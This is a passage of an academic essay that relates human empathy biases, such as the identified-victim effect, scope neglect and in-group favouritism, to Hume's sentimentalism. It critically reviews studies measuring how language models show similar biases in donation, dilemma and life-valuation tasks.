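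Students offered an average of 83.90 shekels for a single child with a name and picture, and 47.17 for one they knew nothing about. For eight children, the averages were 43.48 with pictures and 44.11 without. But the data were noisy. Students offered an average of 26.45 for a single child described only by age, less than for a child with no description, though that difference was not statistically significant.

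Majumder and colleagues repeated the second experiment from this paper with 2,003 Americans and analyzed the answers of 1,835. They asked participants how much of an imaginary five-dollar payment they would give. A name and a picture made no difference, whether the child was alone or one of eight. The five-dollar limit may have hidden some variation, since the average answer was already about three dollars.

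However, participants did not give significantly more to eight children than to one. Kogut and Ritov had also found this scope neglect when they averaged over all their ways of describing the children. The larger sample reproduced the scope neglect but not the special concern for a named child.

The design may explain part of this result, because each participant saw only one version of the appeal. A person who reads about eight children doesn't know that somebody else is reading about one. In another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, which Small and colleagues describe, people could give to a single child, to a group, or to both. Comparing the options removed their preference for the single child, but they still gave similar amounts to the child and to the group. Raters also compare answers, but this would prompt them to think about numbers only if the two answers involved helping different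 numbers of people.

People do respond to proportions. Small (2010) explains that people value saving a life much less when the population at risk is large. For example, ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm people far more than ten deaths in a country of millions.

Culture may also matter. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found that people with collectivist values were more likely to give similar amounts to single victims and to groups, while others favoured the single victim. If it does, a developer's choice of raters could affect whether the raters favour a single victim over a group, but it would not make them care about a group in proportion to its size.

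Scope neglect is a harder objection for a sentimentalist to answer than people's stronger response to a single identifiable victim. Hume's judge can correct for distance by imagining the person close by. He can't correct for numbers in the same way, because nobody can imagine feeling a million times the pity he feels for one child. The judge has to count, and a rationalist will say that the counting then sets the standard, not the pity. Hume could answer that only the verdict has to change, not the feeling, because pity explains why each child matters and arithmetic extends the verdict to all of them.

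### Empathy for one's own side

The large replication gives firmer evidence of parochial empathy. Majumder and colleagues showed participants the same photographs of the sick children, with Russian names and nationality for some participants and American ones for others. People offered less to the Russian children (d = 0.24) and reported less sympathy and distress. They offered about as much to children of no stated nationality as to the American children. Participants may have assumed that these children were American too, so the experiment can't show whether people were giving more to compatriots or less to Russians.

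Other methods give similar results. A 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined 212 effects from economic games and similar tasks. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders (d = 0.32).

Empathy for one's own group may even encourage hostility to others. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, in a 2017 paper on parochial empathy, studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. People who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. Those who felt more for their own group showed the opposite pattern, even after the researchers controlled for general empathy. These are correlations, so strong group loyalty might cause both the empathy and the hostility.

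Partial empathy can also lead to unfairness when no rival group is involved. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Daniel Batson and colleagues played students an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. They asked some students to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. Each student could then move Sheri up the waiting list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

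Critics of empathy often cite this result, but another of Batson's findings helps the sentimentalist. The students who favoured Sheri agreed with the others that doing so was less fair and less moral. Their empathy changed what they did without changing their moral judgment, much as Hume would have expected.

A model trained on ratings could learn to move Sheri up the list if raters choose the answer they would act on, or to leave the list alone if they choose the answer they think is fair.

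### Bloom and Prinz against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses Batson's experiment in a general case against empathy, by which he means feeling what you believe another person feels. He compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to point it at those they already care about. Bloom recommends "rational compassion" instead, which means using reason to work out what would help people, and caring about them without sharing their feelings.

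Loewenstein and Small give examples of this kind of waste. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans donated more blood than was needed, and a large surplus went to waste. They also suggest that the many donations after the 2004 tsunami may have left less for survivors of an earthquake in Pakistan a few months later. Heavy news coverage could explain both cases without any special role for empathy, but the money and blood were misdirected either way.

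The philosopher Jesse Prinz is a sentimentalist who criticises empathy. He thinks moral judgments rest on emotions such as anger and guilt, but denies that empathy has to be among them. People condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim. They also condemn killing a healthy man to give his organs to five dying patients, although they would presumably feel more empathy for the five combined than for the one. Prinz adds that empathy is a weak motive and favours people who are nearby or similar to us.

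If he is right, evidence that empathy is partial does little damage to sentimentalism, because the theory can rest on other feelings. But those feelings may be no more impartial. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished the identified one more severely. This suggests that moral anger, like pity, can be stronger when its target is identified.

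Hume's followers can reply more directly that nobody proposed unregulated empathy as the standard. Antti Kauppinen, in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (2014), argues that moral judgment draws on empathy that people regulate by reference to an ideal perspective. On this view, Bloom's evidence shows what happens when that regulation fails. Bloom could answer that reason does the regulating, and that once reason can tell us whom to care about, we no longer need to share anyone's pain. But his own remedy, rational compassion, uses reasoning to direct a concern for others that reasoning did not supply. He therefore disagrees with Hume more about the value of sharing pain than about the need for feeling.

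### Disgust with no bearing on the act

An incidental emotion is a feeling whose cause has nothing to do with the act being judged, such as disgust at a smell in the room. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested whether such emotions affect moral judgment in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005). They hypnotised suggestible students to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The students then read short stories about wrongdoing and judged the acts more harshly when the story contained their word.

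In a second experiment, Wheatley and Haidt added a story about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. About a third of the students whose version of the story contained their assigned word found fault with Dan. One explained that he just seemed to be up to something.

Later research gives little support to the claim that unrelated disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced such disgust before or during a moral judgment. The average effect was small (d = 0.11), and it fell to −0.01 when they corrected for publication bias. Foul tastes and smells had seemed to have the strongest effect. But when eleven research groups later repeated one of the taste experiments, by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, with 1,137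 people in all, drinking something bitter did not make participants judge more harshly.

Sentimentalists can easily answer this charge in theory. Hume held that a moral feeling must be a response to someone's character, and disgust caused by the word "often" is not. The later experiments also suggest that such disgust rarely affects people's moral judgments.

### Moral dumbfounding

The evidence on disgust at the act itself comes mainly from moral dumbfounding. In 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 31 students about a story in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against any reason a student gave for condemning them. The share of students who thought the act was acceptable rose only from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the rest admitted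 that they could not explain their verdict, and Haidt attributed that verdict to a flash of revulsion.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were from 0 to 100. The claim that the pair would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that nothing bad would result averaged 20.

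They then interviewed 28 others much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm could occur. The interview had changed what they were willing to say but not what they believed. People gave up sound reasons to suit the interviewer, which is a mild case of what Smith feared from the love of approval.

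Royzman and colleagues counted cases of dumbfounding more strictly in a survey of 53 students over several weeks. Only 14 students both accepted that the siblings came to no harm and held that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Ten of these 14 had no objection to the act. The researchers interviewed the other four. Only one of them still personally condemned the act and could not reconcile this with his other views, so one student in 53 counted as dumbfounded.

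In the same survey, students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the siblings, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for whether students believed the relationship would suffer. With 53 people, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect of disgust.

A person can also accept that no harm occurred and still object to the risk, just as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Other psychologists tested this explanation with a version of the story about first cousins. Some participants read three ways the encounter could have gone wrong, such as an unwanted pregnancy. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, they rated the encounter 5.04 on average, while people who read three harmless changes to the story rated it 4.57.

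The dispute continues because the reason someone endorses may not be why they reached their verdict. McHugh and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), objected that Royzman's team excluded anyone who agreed with a suitable reason when shown it. When McHugh's team excluded only people who had also stated the reason themselves, some participants were still dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues concede that a student might first feel that the act is wrong and then infer that it must be harmful. But this does not show that most people condemn the siblings without any reason.

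Royzman and colleagues take their results to support rationalism. The results count against Haidt's use of the story, but Hume's theory does not require people to judge without reasons. On his account, a person who believes the siblings will suffer sympathises with them or their family, and so disapproves. Smith's spectator has to know the facts before he judges. Both theories predict that beliefs about harm will guide condemnation, so the experiment does not decide between them and rationalism.

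### What people could pass on to a model

Scope neglect and a preference for one's own group are the best supported of these biases, and raters probably bring both to their work. Even a small preference could matter. With a d of 0.24, a randomly chosen person giving to the American children would give more than a randomly chosen person giving to the Russian children roughly 57% of the time. If raters also chose the answer that favoured compatriots 57% of the time, a model trained to the optimum with λ = 0.1 and equal starting odds would give that answer about 94% of the time. Recruiting raters from several countries would help with this bias, but not with scope neglect that they all share.

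A model can inherit much less from raters' own concern for named victims, and almost nothing from incidental disgust. If a finished model shows a strong effect of either kind, that effect may come from human writing instead. Charities build appeals around a single child whether or not the method works, and scholars still describe the identified-victim effect as a powerful fact about human nature. *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Zhou, 2026) does so without citing either of the large failed replications. A model that learns to predict such texts could favour the named child more than people do when they give.

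## Tests of finished models: named victims and large numbers

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested whether finished models favour a named child by repeating the best-known charity experiments with sixteen language models from nine companies. The study collected 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments in March and April 2026. The newest models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

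### Five dollars to give away

In the first seven experiments, a model is told that it has earned five dollars for completing a survey and can give any whole number of them to Save the Children. The prompt also describes either food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries or one child, such as Rokia, the girl in the appeal that Small and colleagues used. In the last three experiments, the request is for money for medical treatment instead. All the gifts are hypothetical.

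In the first experiment, Raiyan varied the question, asking what the model would give, what a typical person should give, or what the model would advise. In the other nine, Raiyan told every model to play a participant in an economics study and answer "as a person would". A large gift to Rokia in those nine experiments may show how the model expects people to behave rather than what it would recommend to a user.

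Across the sixteen models in the first experiment, the average gift was $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a Cohen's d of 0.22. This roughly matches the older research on people, for which Lee and Feeley report a correlation of 0.10, equal to a d of about 0.20. It is larger than the effect found in people in the large replications. Raiyan considers the models' effect about twice the human one, but that comparison treats Lee and Feeley's correlation as a d.

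Even the figure of 0.22 is uncertain. Raiyan ran each test at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. An appendix covering all 3,726 answers gives a d of 0.24 at temperature zero, where chance plays almost no part, and 0.10 at temperature 0.7, the setting used for three quarters of the answers. Together these imply a d of about 0.13. The average gifts in the appendix are also lower than the headline averages, so the two calculations probably use different sets of answers.

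The models differed far more than these averages suggest. The table gives Raiyan's results for nine of them. A positive d means the model gave more to the identified child.

| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
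| LLaMA 3 70B, chat-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | not given | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

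Some of the most striking results are fragile. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured the statistical victims at one temperature and the identified child at the other, and GPT-5.2 switched in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the largest effect, but that result is based on 35 answers. Raiyan attributes the reversals in GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to a utilitarian preference that these models acquired in training, but the reversal in Claude Opus 4.6 is a difference of only five cents.

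The repeated answers also add less information than their number suggests. Raiyan wrote five versions of each appeal and showed each version to a model ten times at temperature 0.7. For the chat-tuned LLaMA 3 70B, the published average and effect size are exactly what would result if the model gave $5 to three of the statistical appeals and $3 to the other two every time. The averages for most other models are also multiples of twenty cents, as five fixed answers would produce. A hundred answers from one model may therefore be no more informative than ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and a few others did favour the identified child at both temperatures, but the evidence for each comes from a handful of texts.

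A hypothetical gift may not predict anything a model does in use. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) offers some evidence of a link, since all five models it tested gave donation advice that matched their stated preferences. But those preferences had no significant effect on how well the models carried out longer tasks as agents.

### A name or a story

In the ninth experiment, Raiyan described a single victim in increasing detail. Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase at any step. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered the average to $3.27. It rose again, to $3.62, only when Raiyan gave the model a full story about her braids, her younger brother and her trips to the village well. So a name by itself did not increase the gift, much as it had no effect in the large replication with people.

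The full story also includes Rokia's weight, which is only 28 pounds. A model that gave more after reading the story may have been responding to stronger evidence of need, which would not be a failing.

Another experiment compared one sick child with eight. Kogut and Ritov had found that describing the victims increased giving in people only when there was one victim. In Raiyan's experiment, the description raised the models' average gift in both cases, from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight. The models also rated their own distress and sympathy. The distress ratings statistically accounted for about 27% of the description's effect on giving, and the sympathy ratings for about 6%. Raiyan concludes that simulated distress drives the gifts, as Kogut and Ritov had argued for people. However, the required format put the donation before the ratings. A model writes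 its answer in order, so it may have produced ratings to fit the amount it had already given.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also reports that details about a victim can change a model's moral verdict. In a case about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT-4 and Claude models reversed their preference when told that someone had suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety". Spelling out the consequences of the decision also reversed some models' preferences, while people's shifted only moderately. These models may therefore overreact to whatever a prompt emphasises, whether or not it invites pity.

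*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated a person's character higher when told that someone had wronged that person. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, close to the human figure, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By Hume's standard, this is a clearer error than a generous gift, because pity for a victim is a reason to help, but being wronged is not a quality of the victim's character.

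### Comparison, teaching and reasoning

In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, people lost their preference for a single child when they could compare the options, but Raiyan's models did not. When the models saw only one appeal, they gave an average of $2.94 to the identified child and $2.78 to the statistical victims. When they had to divide five dollars between a child named Rokia, a general fund for the same food crisis and themselves, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, so the gap grew from 16 cents to $1.19.

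Raiyan nevertheless lists comparison among the remedies that work, because its average fell between those for the two separate appeals. The split of the five dollars is better evidence, and the strongest sign of partiality in the study, because the models were shown both causes together. But they were still answering as a person would, and a model might predict that most people would favour Rokia.

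The same instruction could explain the result when Raiyan gave models the lesson about the effect that Small and colleagues had given to people. The models' gifts to the identified child did not change, but their gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents, widening the gap from 36 cents to 54. Raiyan describes this as closely replicating the human result, but the human pattern was the opposite, because the lesson reduced people's gifts to the identified child. If the models were answering as a person would, reading that statistics move people less may have led them to give less to statistical victims.

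Raiyan finds it striking that models failed to correct for an effect they knew about, since 94.5% identified it when asked. But the question printed in the appendix names the effect and asks whether the model is aware of it, so a yes is weak evidence that the model already knew about it. GPT-OSS-20B was the only exception to the general pattern, giving less to the identified child after the lesson without giving less to the others.

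Telling models how they ought to give made little difference either. In one version of the third experiment, the prompt included a statement that favouring identified victims is irrational and an instruction to try to be consistent. The effect was 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 in versions that only described how people react. Each model still received one appeal at a time, so it had no second gift to keep consistent with the first.

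The fifth experiment copied the exercises that Small and colleagues gave to people. Models gave the identified child $2.84 after an arithmetic exercise and $3.35 after an exercise about feelings. Gifts to statistical victims hardly changed. Every model did one exercise or the other, so the result doesn't show whether the arithmetic lowered gifts to the child or the exercise about feelings raised them.

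The least expected result was that asking models to think through their donation step by step before answering increased d from 0.15 to 0.41. The average gift to the identified child rose from $3.00 to $3.26, while the gift to statistical victims stayed at about $2.84. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, but did not check this against the models' written reasoning.

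Differences between the appeals could also explain the result. Rokia's appeal describes how a gift will help to feed her and give her schooling and medical care. The statistical appeal describes the famine but not what a donation would do about it. Models were instructed to consider the impact of their donation and the most effective use of the money. A model following that instruction would have more reason to donate to Rokia, even if it had no special concern for individuals.

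Only explicitly utilitarian reasoning removed the effect (d = −0.05). When Raiyan told models to consider lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare, they gave statistical victims $3.23, up from $2.83, and the identified child $3.15, up from $3.00. Unlike the lesson given to people, this instruction evened out the gifts without making them smaller.

### When ignoring numbers is a mistake

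Raiyan's seventh experiment varied the number of starving children from one to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of about 14 cents for every tenfold increase in victims. The number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in gifts. LLaMA 3 70B gave much less as the number grew, while gifts from Qwen3-235B and IBM's Granite 3.3 did not change. Comparisons such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" raised gifts for the largest numbers but did not stop the decline.

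Part of the fall may be due to how the victims were described rather than how many there were. The single victim was a named child, Amara, aged six, but the larger groups were anonymous.

Raiyan assumes that a rational giver would give more as the number of victims rises, but this is doubtful when the giver has only five dollars. If five dollars feeds one child for a week, it does so whether one child is hungry or three million are. A larger disaster calls for a larger total response, but not for a larger gift from every donor, so giving the same amount in each case would be reasonable. Giving less to three million is harder to defend, because a dollar feeds a child just as well when other children are hungry too.

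The comparison between Rokia and the famine has a similar problem. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the effect as a willingness to spend more to save identified people than to save an equal number of unidentified people. Raiyan's appeals, like the originals, set one girl against millions, so they change the number of victims as well as how much the reader knows about them.

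For the same reason, the models may not have been wrong to give $3.59 both to one fully described child and to eight, a result Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". Nothing in the prompt indicates that treating eight children costs no more than treating one. In Kogut and Ritov's original experiment the cost was the same, so each shekel did eight times as much good for the group, and offering the same amount was harder to justify.

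Economists have a stricter way to test for scope neglect. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey about paying to clean up rivers and lakes, comparing a larger improvement with a smaller one that it wholly contained. They asked each model to advise a household rather than answer as a member of one. They argue that a person may have limited attention, but an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made an error.

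The models voted for or against each policy at ten levels of annual tax, from $20 to $3,000. Alexander and Kling defined the value a model placed on a policy as the lowest tax at which it voted yes less than half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models, never valued the whole region less than the local area inside it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in five of eight comparisons, though only one of these reversals was statistically significant under a second method of estimation. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000, so its answers can't be used to test sensitivity to scope.

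A model passes this test as long as the value it assigns does not fall as the benefit grows. For a modest improvement in water quality, Alexander and Kling's estimates for Sonnet 5 rise from $1,155 for the local area to $1,463 for a region about 25 times larger. A household benefits less from a distant river than from a nearby one, so nobody can say how much more it should pay for the larger region. People in the original survey valued the two improvements about equally, at $316 for the local area and $300 for the region. On this question the newer models are at least as sensitive to scope as people are, though the survey concerned water quality, not victims.

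A model's stated feelings may also barely vary with quantity even when its choices take quantity into account. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. They fitted the ratings with a curve in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. A gain ten times as large feels ten times as good if ρ is 1, but only about 1.6 times as good if ρ is 0.2. When nine chat-tuned models rated each amount separately, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. It rose to between 0.87 and 0.98 when two of them rated all the amounts together.

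Most of the models considered the amounts when choosing between gambles. Five of the nine accepted the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and no more than 10% of the time when it had the lower. This resembles Hume's distinction between a feeling and a corrected judgment, although the experiment doesn't show that the models feel anything. It also suggests that a model with flat ratings of concern may not neglect scope in its decisions.

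Models seem to rank saving more lives above saving fewer. Researchers can use a model's choices between outcomes to score how much it values each one, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) did for people of different nationalities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such scores for different numbers of lives. For one model, saving two humans scored 2.27 and saving sixty scored 2.91, an increase of only 0.64 for thirty times as many lives.

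### Victims near and far

In the final experiment, Raiyan changed the sick child's home from Mali to Moldova or to Appalachia, in the United States. Models gave an average of $4.08 to Emily in Appalachia and $3.80 to Rokia in Mali (d = 0.30). For statistical victims, the gap between the two places was eight cents. The prompt didn't give the models a location, but if we assume they answer as Americans would, the larger gift to Emily fits Hume's view that we respond more strongly to people who resemble us.

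GPT-OSS-20B contributed heavily to the result, giving Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76. If all sixteen models supplied equal numbers of answers, it would account for about 11 of the 28 cents. The chat-tuned LLaMA models gave the full $5 wherever the child lived, so their donations could not show a preference.

The difference between the identified child and the statistics was much larger here than in the first experiment, with a d of about 1 or more in every region. Some of that difference may reflect urgency, because the individual children were in danger of dying, whereas the text about Appalachia mainly described poverty and poor access to healthcare.

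Raiyan showed the models one place at a time, which may affect even the direction of a bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave fourteen models requests for help with rent, education or medical bills from people whose names suggested different ethnic groups. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. The preference for Emily might shrink or reverse if models had to choose between her and Rokia.

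### Does approval training amplify the effect?

Raiyan argues that training on human approval makes models favour identified victims more, because raters reward sympathetic answers. The main evidence comes from Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, where the effect was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the chat-tuned version.

The two models are much closer in dollars, however. The base model gave the identified child 86 cents more than the statistical victims, and the chat-tuned model gave her 99 cents more. Cohen's d nearly triples mostly because the chat-tuned model's answers varied less. The published figures imply a spread of about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the chat-tuned one. If the chat-tuned model's answers had varied as much as the base model's, its 99-cent gap would have given a d of only 0.54. At temperature 0.7, the only setting for which the appendix covers both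 models, the gaps are 75 and 80 cents.

Tuning raised the model's average gift by $1.89 for the identified child and by $1.76 for the statistical victims. The tuned model gave the full five dollars to every identified child, so a higher limit might have revealed a larger gap. But chat-tuning includes training on example answers as well as on human approval, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

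Meta's smaller pair of models, with eight billion parameters each, is uninformative. The chat-tuned version gave five dollars every time. The base version often failed to answer in the required format. In its few readable answers, it gave less to the identified child overall ($1.40 against $3.00), but more in the 18 answers at temperature zero ($3.75 against $3.00).

Raiyan also notes that GPT-OSS-120B showed a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B, but both are chat-tuned, so this compares model sizes and doesn't isolate preference training. Raiyan further argues that step-by-step reasoning amplified the effect in models trained to be helpful and reversed it in GPT-OSS-20B, which is again a comparison between finished models. The paper's most dramatic figure, a d of 6.37 for the chat-tuned LLaMA 3 70B, arises because the model always gave the identified child five dollars, which left almost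 no variation to divide the difference by. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also went through preference training, and overall neither favoured the identified child.

Flat responses to quantity can appear without any preference training. Marks and Vollberg found a ρ of about 0.07 in the base version of LLaMA 3.1 405B, meaning that a tenfold gain raised its rating by only about 17%. They consider the result preliminary, and it concerns sums of money rather than victims. But the base model's ratings were as flat as those of many chat-tuned models, which suggests that a model can learn from human text alone to rate large and small amounts nearly the same.

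## Tests of finished models: partiality between groups

Americans offer less to a sick child when they believe the child is Russian. A language model has no country, so the equivalent bias is less obvious. A model might favour its own group in a stretched sense, perhaps other AI systems or the people it is prompted to speak for. It might favour the groups its training text mostly describes, which for English text means Americans and other Westerners. Raiyan's models fit this, since they gave more to a child in Appalachia than to one in Mali. Or it might favour groups that developers or raters want to protect from prejudice, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. That would also be partial by Hume's standard, but it would come from an attempt to correct human bias.

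### Impartiality in principle

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked fifteen chat-tuned models to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with nine statements from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian views in people. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everybody's good equally, even when this requires self-sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, which means hurting some people to help a greater number. The researchers worded the instructions for each statement in six ways, some with the scale reversed, and gave each version to every model ten times.

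An earlier sample of 282 people averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence. Ten of the fifteen models scored significantly higher, up to 6.14 for one of Google's small Gemma models. Of the larger models, GPT-4 (3.64) and LLaMA 3 70B (4.01) did not differ significantly from people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) and Claude 3 Opus (3.13) scored lower. On instrumental harm, where people averaged 3.31, nine models scored significantly lower, including GPT-4 at 2.04. Nine of the fifteen models also rated ninety new statements, with similar results.

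The low scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro don't show that these models favour some people over others. One of the statements is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if it could do others a great deal of good. Somebody could reject this as too demanding and still think a foreigner's hunger matters as much as a neighbour's. A high score doesn't show equal treatment either, because a model can endorse equal concern in general and still favour one group when it has to choose.

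*AI Psychometrics* reports less favorable results from another questionnaire, given to earlier models. These models put more weight on authority, purity and loyalty to one's own group than politically moderate Americans do.

### Car crashes and lifeboats

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 similar dilemmas each. The characters vary at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each attribute separately. A score of 0.4 for gender means a model spares women 40 percentage points more often than men, and a negative score means it spares men more often.

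| | Women over men | Fit over unfit people | Humans over pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | above 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | about −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (latest version tested) | 0.2 | −0.3 | above 0.7 |

The three Claude models in the table also spared people of low status more often than people of high status (−0.3), whereas human participants spared people of high status more often (0.3).

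Some of these figures look like the sharpening that preference training produces. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a 55/45 split in favour of women, and GPT-4's 0.4 to a 70/30 split. But sharpening can't turn a majority for fit people into a majority for unfit ones. That reversal must have another cause, perhaps raters who disagreed with the Moral Machine's public, guidelines against prejudice, or the training text. The reversal resembles protection of a disfavoured group more than parochial empathy.

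The study scores models by how closely their answers match human answers, and proprietary models and larger open models scored highest. This is the wrong measure for the present question because the human answers favour fit people and people of high status, so a model that ignored fitness and status would score lower.

The preferences were also unstable in some model families. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured a car's passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* likewise describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

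*Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026) collected 50,400 answers from nine models to four dilemmas. In two, the model can help only one person, by offering a lift on a snowy night or pulling someone out of the sea. In the other two, it must harm one person, by throwing someone out of an overloaded balloon or choosing whom to hit when a car's brakes fail. The people differ in age, gender, dress, skin colour, race, looks or disability, or in two of these.

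Overall, the models favoured people whom the prompt called modest in dress, black, good-looking or disabled. They disfavoured people in luxury dress and people whom the prompt called yellow, unpleasant-looking or non-disabled. The preferences for black and disabled people fit the idea of protection. Some choices to save a disabled person are also easy to defend, since that person may be less able to reach the shore. The preference for good-looking people has no similar defence and is a familiar human bias.

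The order of the options suggests a simpler explanation. The paper lists the attributes as modest, stylish, luxury; black, white, yellow; and good-looking, standard-looking, unpleasant-looking. In all three cases the models favoured the first and disfavoured the last. Xu and colleagues say they did not vary their prompts. If the prompts kept this order, a tendency to pick the first option would produce similar results in the two rescue dilemmas. It would also explain why, when the brakes failed, the models mostly chose to hit the modestly dressed person and the eight-year-old, who come first in their lists. But in the balloon dilemma they mostly threw out the person in luxury dress and the seventy-year-old, who come last. The preference for disabled people is also harder to explain this way, because "disabled" comes second of two.

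Xu and colleagues also conclude that open-weight models favour marginalised groups more strongly, while closed models tend to favour mainstream ones. This comparison is hard to rely on because the paper gives opposite accounts of which kind of model a positive score indicates, and because in the harmful dilemmas the group a model picks more often is the one it harms. The study also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether any model is more partial than people are.

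### Exchange rates between lives

Unlike these two studies, *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, compared nationalities. It estimated how many lives from one country a model treats as equal to one life from another.

The method has three steps. The model first chooses between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another. It must answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair in both orders and repeat it to get a probability. They then give every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

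P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matches the model's choices as closely as possible. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives one half when the two utilities are equal. Finally they fit a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as a given number from another. If two countries have the same slope a, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

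GPT-4o weighted one Japanese life as equal to roughly ten American lives. It ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. According to Pirate Wires, an online publication, the same results put one Nigerian life at about twenty American lives.

Parochial empathy predicts the opposite of these results. An American company built GPT-4o, and there is a great deal of English text about Americans, yet the model valued them far less than the others. A tendency to protect poorer or less powerful groups explains the high value of Nigerian and Pakistani lives, but not why Japanese lives rank so far above American ones, since Japan is also a rich country.

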